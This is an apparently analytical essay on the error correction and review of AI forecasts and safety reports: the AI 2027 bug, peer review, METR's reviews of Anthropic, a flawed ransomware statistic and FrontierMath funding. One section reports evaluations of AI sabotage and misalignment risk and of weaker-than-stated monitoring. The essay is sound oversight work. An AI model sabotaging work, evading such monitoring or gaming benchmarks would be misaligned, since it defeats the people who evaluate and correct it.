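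Even here readers have to trust Lifland to some extent. The original write-up didn't include the formula, so nobody could check which version he had intended. If he had meant the second version and later decided it was implausible, the same edit to the code would have been a changed assumption rather than a corrected error. His best evidence is that the code stored each multiplier with 1 subtracted, which would be a strange choice for someone who planned to interpolate the whole multiplier. That is convincing enough, but publishing the equations originally would have removed the doubt.

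Together, the fixes and improvements moved the median in this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug accounts for about a third of those 27 months. The rest came from other points titotal and Johnson had raised and from a few improvements the authors made.

Lifland's overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the model, had been 2030 from the start, so the corrections brought the model closer to his existing view. The authors called revisions of this size normal, and said that fixing one estimate in an earlier model by Tom Davidson would bring its date for transformative AI forward by about ten years. If so, a single date from a model of this kind is a poor basis for planning.

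### What the published page shows

Most of the notes on the forecast's web page date from December 2025, about six months after the critique. The table sorts the main changes.

| What changed | Kind of revision | How the authors recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for AI's effect on research | Bug | A note with both results, the cause and the nine-month effect |
| Curve in a graph shared on social media | Bug | A revised graph, marked as edited |
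| An argument about delays before release | Faulty reasoning, which the authors conceded | The argument is still there, marked as mistaken |
| Lifland's estimate of the time needed to cut costs | Faulty reasoning, which he conceded | A note with a better calculation; the old estimate remains |
| Model settings in the May 2025 version | Changed assumptions | A dated line at the top, and new results beside the old ones |
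| AI progress since publication | New data | A link to a newer model; details are on the authors' blog |
| Chance of superexponential growth | Disagreement | The original 45% and 40% remain, with a new disclaimer about relying on judgement |

The two cases of faulty reasoning are closest to bugs, since the authors agree that the reasoning was wrong. One was an argument about release delays. OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, while xAI released Grok 3 about a month after training it. Lifland and Jurkovic took this shrinking delay as a sign that progress was accelerating. Titotal pointed out that it suggests the opposite, because shrinking delays make progress measured by release dates look faster than it was.

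The note about the formula has everything a good correction needs, but it is deep in the section on the other forecasting method, and the updates at the top of the page don't mention it. The authors handled the May version less well. They dated it 7 May, but titotal recorded the site changing on 8 June, and Lifland apologised for updating the forecast quietly.

The two sides also disagreed about whether some passages were errors. Lifland and Jurkovic had called one of their curves "exponential", although it grew faster than exponentially once they included AI's help with research. Titotal thought this misrepresented the code. Lifland and Jurkovic said it was merely unclear, and added a few words to explain it. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later.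 Both can be true because the probabilities trail off over decades, so more than half of the total can fall after the most likely year. But many people must have read the title as a prediction, and they saw the note seven months late or not at all.

### The disagreement that remained

The authors give two main arguments for superexponential growth. One is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The other is that going from a one-year task to a two-year task mostly takes more of the same planning and error correction, whereas very short tasks depend on specialised knowledge that doesn't carry over as easily.

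Titotal doubted that long tasks get easier in this way, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The infinity argument also does little to establish when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be.

On reflection, the authors decided that 45% had been too low. The critique led them to fix a bug and lengthen the forecast, but on the central question they moved further from the critic. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people still "strongly disagree" about that question, and that the disagreement can produce vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Finding a method that depends less on the disputed assumption seems more useful than arguing about it further.

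### Where the forecasts stand

At the end of 2025, the authors replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The change came largely from a new assumption that AI would help less before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note raising the figure to about 75% as more data came in, and left the original visible.

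AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the authors as drifting towards FutureSearch's own later dates during 2025 before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a stake in that account because it had contributed the most cautious estimates to the original forecast, but the dates support it.

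The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They asked readers to point out mistakes and listed possible reasons why their model had been wrong.

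The new evidence supports AI 2027's broad claim that 2027 was plausible, but it doesn't show that the 2025 model was right. METR estimated how much AI is speeding up research at one company, not whether each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the last. Titotal objected that the authors hadn't shown their curve to be the right one, and that objection could hold even if the forecast came true.

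The original model gave a 55% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and the corrected model gave 30%. If one did arrive by then, the outcome would favour the version with the bug by nearly two to one, but its formula would still be wrong.

The bug doesn't settle the argument in titotal's favour either. The corrected model kept the disputed superexponential curve and still gave a substantial chance to 2027. The curve also matched past data better than it had before the fix, although the authors attributed much of that to luck.

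### Should forecasts go through peer review?

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, saw titotal's critique as "vindication" of his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". He called the authors' reply a "non-response". The forecast was already a formal model, with about 300 lines of public code, so the episode bears mainly on his call for peer review.

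In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Cowen's position absurd, writing, "This is the peer! This is the review!" His argument assumes that authors who post in public will attract careful critics and listen to them, and that traditional peer review is too broken to do better. He isn't neutral, since AI Futures Project thanks him on its *About Us* page for reviewing the scenario before publication.

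dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, makes a similar case at more length. In dynomight's caricature of journal publishing, authors hide their flaws from the reviewers, who are unpaid and distracted and tend to share the authors' habits of thought. When someone finds a mistake later, specialists hear about it through gossip and outsiders never do. An author who posts quickly, answers questions and accepts some criticisms may do better, as long as people don't punish mistakes so harshly that authors become defensive.

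A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended journals on the grounds that reviewers read the work before the public does, and an editor independent of the authors decides whether the revisions are good enough. Peer review also doesn't stop anyone from criticising the work afterwards. The AI 2027 authors decided which of titotal's points to accept. Most people who saw the scenario will never read the critique and lack the time or expertise to check the model themselves.

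Another commenter replied to dynomight that machine learning already works much like dynomight's ideal, and that public critics concentrate on a few famous papers. The commenter argued that nobody writes a LessWrong post about a paper that barely got into COLT, a learning theory conference, whereas peer review at least makes some expert read it.

Mowshowitz partly concedes this. Titotal had been happy to ignore the forecast until it kept spreading, and Mowshowitz advises people who want peer review to "Earn it with views". But those viewers read the uncorrected version. Public criticism is therefore more useful for correcting famous forecasts than for deciding whether to believe a new one.

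It is hard to know whether a journal would have caught the bug. A referee would probably have asked for the equations and a better reason for the 10%, and writing out the equations might have exposed the mistake. A referee who only read the text could not have found it, and RAND's reviewers missed something simpler. At the usual pace of peer review, a forecast submitted in April 2025 would also not have appeared until some time between October 2025 and April 2027, possibly after its most likely year had begun. For forecasts that date so quickly, it makes more sense to pay an independent modeller to spend a week running the code before launch.

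### Bounties, bets and forum practices

Independent researchers have no editor to make them correct errors, but they can reward critics for finding them. The AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, provided the change would have led them to write the scenario substantially differently. The payments to titotal and Johnson show that the authors will reward people who embarrass them, but the money may not have prompted the criticism. titotal said they wrote because the scenario kept spreading. The sum was also small for so much work, and the same programme offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

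A bounty works best for bugs, because the authors decide who gets paid and can hardly deny a bug once someone has pointed it out. For disagreements, AI Futures Project offers bets. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes one for $100 on whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028, with an outside judge. In another, Jan Kulveit risks $800 to win $100 by betting that AI 2027 will turn out less accurate than a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. A bet commits both sides to a result neither can reinterpret later, but it tests the prediction and not the reasoning. AI Futures Project also found that most proposed bets came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028.

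An organisation can also list all its mistakes on one public page, much as the IPCC does with its errata. Such a page would have helped readers of AI 2027, because the corrections are spread over the front page, a long supplement and several blog posts. The organisation would still choose what to include, so a short list might mean that it made few errors or that it left some out.

On forums, writers often mark corrections inside the text. Titotal claimed that the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, then retracted the claim after they showed that it was there. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median, then added in brackets that it plausibly would. He left the first statement in place, so readers can see that he changed his mind, though not when. These edits are easy to make and need nobody's permission, which also means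 that nobody can require them.

LessWrong also selects the best posts of each year. Greenblatt (2025) revised his expectations in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* after a year of somewhat faster progress without the very large jumps he had thought possible. A prediction market linked to the post gave it a 13% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025. A yearly selection gives readers a reason to revisit old posts in light of later events. But a post with a serious error would be left off the list along with most of the sound ones, and someone who found it through a search engine would see no warning.

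## Checking a report before it is published

Many people had already read the AI 2027 forecast when titotal published the critique of it. A publisher can use any of five checks to find mistakes before its readers do.

| Check | Who does it | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Colleagues of the authors | Weak reasoning, and errors about things the organisation knows well | Assumptions that everyone there shares |
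| External review chosen by the publisher | Outside experts whom the publisher invites | Errors that take specialist knowledge to spot | Faults in data or code that the reviewers never see |
| Double-blind review | Outside experts who don't know the authors' names, and whose names the authors don't know | The same errors, with less deference to well-known authors | The same faults; in a small field, reviewers may also guess who wrote the report |
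| Replication from released data or code | Anyone who reruns the analysis | Bugs, and results that depend on one arbitrary choice | Bad data, since the rerun uses the same data |
| Outside review with confidential evidence | An evaluator who reads internal documents and questions staff | Public claims that don't match the private evidence | Whatever the company doesn't hand over |

Someone had to ask where RAND's data came from to discover that its analysis of cannabis shops was missing police data. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the gap. An outsider running METR's code might have noticed the stray penalty, which could not be found by reading the text. If organisations release code at all, they usually release it with the report, so replication tends to come too late to protect the first readers.

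Organisations can also publish the reviews of their reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic released it with an internal review by two named employees and an external review by METR, so readers could compare the two.

Review at think tanks can be informal. On Think Tanks, a website about policy institutes, describes review at ten think tanks in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Nine had a peer-review policy, but only four of those had written it down. Senior managers usually ran the process. When a reviewer and an author disagreed, they normally settled it between themselves, whereas at a journal the editor would decide.

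### Review at RAND and GovAI

RAND has had written quality standards since 1997. The latest revision, from 2022, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. The rigor standard, which bears most directly on whether a report is right, calls for replicable research and recommendations that follow logically from the findings. Under the transparency standard, researchers must document their data, methods, assumptions, limitations and sources of support.

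RAND applies these standards when a project starts, while it is under way, and to the finished product. Early review makes problems easier to fix. If someone had asked in the first week which police forces the crime website covered, the cannabis researchers could have looked for other data. Once there is a finished draft, the same question can ruin the whole project, so it is harder to ask and to answer honestly.

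RAND's published standards don't specify who picks the reviewers, how many there are or whether they can stop publication, though RAND may cover this in internal rules. RAND's *Research Integrity* says the institute guards against conflicts of interest by training staff, screening projects and requiring disclosure.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, puts its reports through double-blind review. One of these reports, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), covers how to turn the results of biological tests of AI models into estimates of risk. Righetti thanks two reviewers by name, Jassi Pannu and Coleman Breen. He also thanks Pannu for discussions or interviews over the previous year, so she may well have recognised whose draft she was reading. This is not improper, since few people know both biology and AI well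 and most of them probably know each other. But hiding names may achieve less here than in a large field like cardiology.

Righetti also used a less common check, which seems more informative than the label "peer reviewed". He asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) to make their own estimates for his model. In his main scenario, he estimated 14,000 expected deaths a year, while the reviewers' median was 8,000. He published both figures and put the model online so that readers could try other assumptions. However, the reviewers mostly worked within his model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that he built it correctly.

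### Reviewing authors with conflicts of interest

A reviewer who looks for errors may not think to ask whether the authors stand to gain from their advice. RAND required reviewers to ask this about *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues. The authors interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held a workshop. More than 20 experts took part and ranked possible projects for protecting AI systems by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a section on each top priority.

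Four of the twelve authors disclosed a stake in the results. The table compares their interests with the rankings.

| Company | Authors' interest | Recommendations that could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems | It employs three authors, two of whom are co-founders with equity | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, or simulated attacks (2nd for cost-effectiveness); public-private partnerships (6th for importance); auditing protocols (7th for importance); wider security standards |
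| Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents | One author, who did the work while at RAND, is a co-founder and chief operating officer | Permission rules for agents (3rd for importance); formal verification, or mathematical proof of security properties (9th for importance); risk management for agents (10th for importance, 4th for cost-effectiveness) |

Five of the ten top-ranked priorities could therefore bring business to an author's company. This doesn't prove bias, because people often start companies to work on what they already believe is important. The top priority, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI, also has no obvious link to either firm.

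RAND gave the reviewers the full disclosure before they read the paper. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had to declare their own interests, and according to the disclosure they had no financial stake in any organisation the recommendations could affect. This is a good procedure that other publishers could easily copy.

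Irregular's researchers still helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and reviewed the sections that other people wrote. A reviewer can spot a loaded question in an interview protocol, but will find it much harder to notice an option missing from the list or an expert who wasn't invited. The disclosure also doesn't cover the experts who did the ranking. Many of them presumably work in AI security, and people tend to think their own field deserves more money.

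There is also no entry for the authors from Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company, or from Prometheus, another company. They may have had nothing to declare under RAND's rules, but a security company has a fairly clear interest in more spending on security. Gekker and colleagues' disclosure includes the questions that RAND put to the reviewers but not their answers, so readers would not know if a reviewer had thought that a ranking looked suspiciously convenient.

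### STREAM and what developers leave out

Reviewers also need enough detail to interpret the results. AI developers test new models for knowledge that could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and publish the scores in system cards. A score of 60% means very little if the reader doesn't know what the questions were like or how a human expert would have done.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what such a report should disclose about each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). It has 28 criteria in six groups:

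- Threat relevance: what the test measures, which scores would show that a worrying ability is present or absent, and a sample question.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what testers did to get its best performance.
- Performance: typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
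- Baseline: how humans did on the same test, or why a human comparison would make no sense.
- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria require specific details because a developer could satisfy a vague criterion with a vague sentence. For example, a developer gets full credit on thresholds only if it states whether it chose them before or after running the test. The timing matters because someone who already knows the score can easily pick a threshold just above it.

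A developer can leave out details that could help an attacker and lose no points, provided it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues include staff of METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Both organisations do outside evaluations, so developers could ask these employers for such statements. Even so, it is hard to think of a better way to check details that should not be published.

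In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each test separately, and all three then met to settle differences. They sent their judgements to the companies, which could object before publication.

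The 28 criteria count as 23 because some are alternatives (a test with human graders doesn't need the questions about automated graders). Sixteen of the 23 were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one. But these totals take the best example of each practice from anywhere in the three reports, and the results for any single test were much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

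No company met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, fully described how it got the best performance from its model, or specified what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last gap is the most worrying for a reviewer, because a claim is hard to test without knowing what would count against it.

A missing detail can mislead readers. For example, OpenAI tested o3 on questions about laboratory problems in virology, using a format with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did disclose its format, and it could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published only after the o3 report. But without a warning that the format was easier, a reader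 would probably have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the humans had taken the harder format and Gemini the easier one, so that comparison flatters the model.)

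These three reports appeared before STREAM did, so the results are a poor guide to what companies publish now. Other developers' reports at the time were probably worse, because Reed and colleagues chose these three for being among the most detailed available. All three scorers had helped to write the standard. More importantly, STREAM rates only how tests are reported. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could comply in full and still have run a badly flawed test, but the standard is meant to give outsiders enough information to notice.

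### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, even in a very detailed report. When Anthropic reports on catastrophic risk, it lets METR see some of this material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, drew on unredacted drafts as well as the public text.

The arrangement has already led to changes. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another review if the actual changes affected its opinion. Journals seldom publish exchanges between referees and authors in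 this much detail.

METR published more reviews in the autumn. The terms differed each time.

| Published in 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November, on automated R&D | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Redact anything not already public | Heavy redactions in the accompanying assessment |
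| 9 November, on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | Access to the model through a programming interface, and some information from Anthropic | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

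METR saw much more for its November work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, described a METR team's access as "employee-like". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

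METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up.

The disagreement about speed was over wording. According to an August article in Benzinga (2026), Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just under double the pace. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly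 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, and no journal would print a correction for it. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5, and an outsider would have needed the private version to find out how close the figure was to two.

### What METR could not show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the November review. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Unlike the measure in the August report, this one compares the pace of progress with the past, whatever the cause. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not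 have surprised the team, and that the estimate from test scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether any finding depended on the missing material, so it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the missing details more important.

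Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing, and declined to give the committee the unredacted text. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

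Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If rivals could use the evidence to speed up their own research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the same reason would justify redacting almost any good evidence of acceleration, so the public would be least able to check the most alarming findings. Byrne's request offers a solution, because a second reader with full access could check METR's judgement without anyone publishing the details. The committee would probably need technical advisers to do this check well.

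Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, had already complained that the companies' outside reviewers were not truly independent. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company, and METR (2026) states that it did the Mythos 5.2 work without pay. But METR still depends on Anthropic for permission to see the evidence, and an evaluator that expects to come back next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

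### Reviewed reports and journal articles

A think tank or company with a serious review process may claim that its reports are as reliable as journal articles. This is a lower standard than it seems, because peer reviewers at the leading machine-learning conferences have accepted papers with serious errors. Researchers could compare the two kinds of review directly by planting the same errors in think-tank and journal manuscripts and counting how many each group of reviewers found.

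Outside review at an AI company can be more thorough than a journal's. METR had access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. A referee who had only the August report would have seen a cautious sentence about a factor of two and had no reason to object to it.

The bigger difference is that a journal's editor can refuse to publish a paper until the authors fix the problems reviewers found, whereas METR cannot hold back Anthropic's report. METR can publish its objections, which is valuable, but when it found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, the report had already been public for more than two months. The October and November reviews appeared at least nine weeks after the August report they assessed, so its first readers had no outside opinion to compare with the company's own.

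## How money affects what is claimed and corrected

An evaluator that works without pay may still want to stay on good terms with the company it reviews. Most publishers of AI safety reports have more direct interests, because they sell products, need grants or want to attract investors. Many readers therefore discount what such publishers claim. The argument for doing this has three premises:

- The publisher gains if readers believe the claim.
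- This gain affects what the publisher studies, how it words the results and which errors it leaves uncorrected.
- Readers cannot check the claim for themselves.

Nearly everyone who makes a claim gains from being believed, including university researchers who need publications and critics who want an audience. It therefore helps to ask whether the publisher would have gained as much from the opposite finding. A statistics office that counts cyberattacks would probably keep its budget whether the number rose or fell, while a company that sells protection against them would do better if it rose.

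The third premise matters because a publisher's motive is only a substitute for evidence, so readers who can examine the data have much less reason to care who paid for it.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. In April 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school, published a working paper with Safe Security, a company that sells AI software for estimating cyber risk. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware incidents to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, including one of the company's founders.

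To get the figure, Siegel and colleagues labelled eight groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, without examining each incident for signs of AI. The table combines their 2024 counts with the source they cited for each group.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Source cited beside the count |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
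| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on a group allegedly "powered by AI" |
| **Eight "AI-enabled" groups** | **2,272** | |
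| Play | 340 | Not counted as AI-enabled |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted as AI-enabled |
| **All ten groups** | **2,811** | |

The last row shows a second problem. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as the total number of recorded incidents, but it equals the number of attacks by these ten groups in 2024 and leaves out attacks by any other group. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, and nobody can calculate a share of all ransomware attacks from it. The heading above the list describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would have made the figure 100%.

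The evidence for the labels was also thin. None of the four government advisories, all from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025) in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. The groups covered by those advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents, or about three-quarters. The page on Akira made a prediction about 2025, which can't show what the group did in 2024. Siegel and colleagues cited other sources elsewhere, including a Microsoft blog post, for a longer list of 29 attackers, but they never defined "AI-enabled" or released the incident data.

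The claim was worded more strongly in the paper's executive summary than in its results. In the results, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". A group could fit that description if one member had used a chatbot to improve an email. In the executive summary, they wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

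### Criticism and withdrawal

In late October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said he monitored many of the groups himself and the claims about them were untrue. He also objected that the paper described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder when he read the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025).

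Beaumont's experience wouldn't by itself prove the figure wrong, since an attacker could use AI without leaving a trace. Gooding compared the paper with a 2025 report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA found that criminals were using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and similar tasks, but the only AI-driven ransomware it described was in controlled demonstrations. The paper's tables alone show that the 80.83% figure had no sound basis.

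Safe Security had an obvious interest in the result. Siegel and colleagues recommended AI tools that estimate cyber risk and cited a post on Safe Security's website as their source. The title page lists the two employees' jobs, but the 31-page paper has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest.

Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. This may have been an advisory board, whose members have less power over a company than directors do, but readers of the paper would still have wanted to know. According to Gooding, the research programme is also a consortium that companies pay to join. She points out that readers could easily mistake MIT's name on a working paper for a sign of peer review.

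MIT Sloan took the paper offline by 31 October and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel, who directs the programme, said the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said one of the main points was the need to find a way to measure AI's use in ransomware. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had reported a measurement to two decimal places. It is unclear whether the revised version ever appeared.

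This was only a withdrawal, since the note did not state that the findings were unreliable, but Techzine called it a retraction. MIT could have been as clear about the ransomware figure as it had been five months earlier, when it publicly declared that it had no confidence in Toner-Rodgers's data. MIT Sloan also gave its blog post a more neutral title that omitted the figure, without telling earlier readers that the figure was wrong.

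The case clearly satisfies the first premise, because Safe Security would have gained nothing from a finding that ransomware groups hardly used AI. It is weaker evidence for the second. Money may have affected the choice of subject and the strong wording, but four people who were excited about AI could have made the same mistakes without a financial incentive.

The third premise is only half true here, because readers could not examine the incidents but could have added up the groups and noticed where the total came from. Journalists didn't do this. In September, for example, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic was not theoretical because it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". A claim that readers can check may still go unchecked for months if it comes from a respected university.

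### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The influence of money was easier to see in the case of FrontierMath, because it was written into a contract. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark only after that report, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts.

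*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement Epoch AI published in early 2025, describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

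Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before o3 launched. The first readers of the benchmark paper therefore didn't know that one of the companies being tested had paid for the test. This is direct evidence for the second premise, at least for disclosure, because the contract let OpenAI decide when the public would learn its name.

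More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, reportedly without knowing of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI acknowledged that many of them had not known and that it should have been more systematic about telling them. The contract only partly excused this, since it allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Some might have declined to take part had they known, but they could not make that choice after handing over their problems.

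None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't verify this, but they can estimate the effect of a milder misuse, which is testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Suppose OpenAI had ten equally good versions, each expected to solve a quarter of 250 problems. Luck would raise the best score by about 4 percentage points on average, whereas o3 beat the previous record by 23. Picking a lucky version would therefore not explain the jump, though OpenAI could have gained more by tuning a model repeatedly against the answers.

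The 50 problems with hidden solutions allow a better test, because Epoch can compare a model's score on them with its score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen. With only 50 problems, though, the comparison can detect only a large difference. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them could by chance fall anywhere from about 13% to 37%.

FrontierMath fits the third premise much better than the ransomware paper does. Our World in Data (2026) notes that only 12 of its problems are public. Epoch has a good reason to keep the rest private, since developers could train their models on published problems and make the scores meaningless. But readers then have to trust whoever holds the answers, so they need to know who that is.

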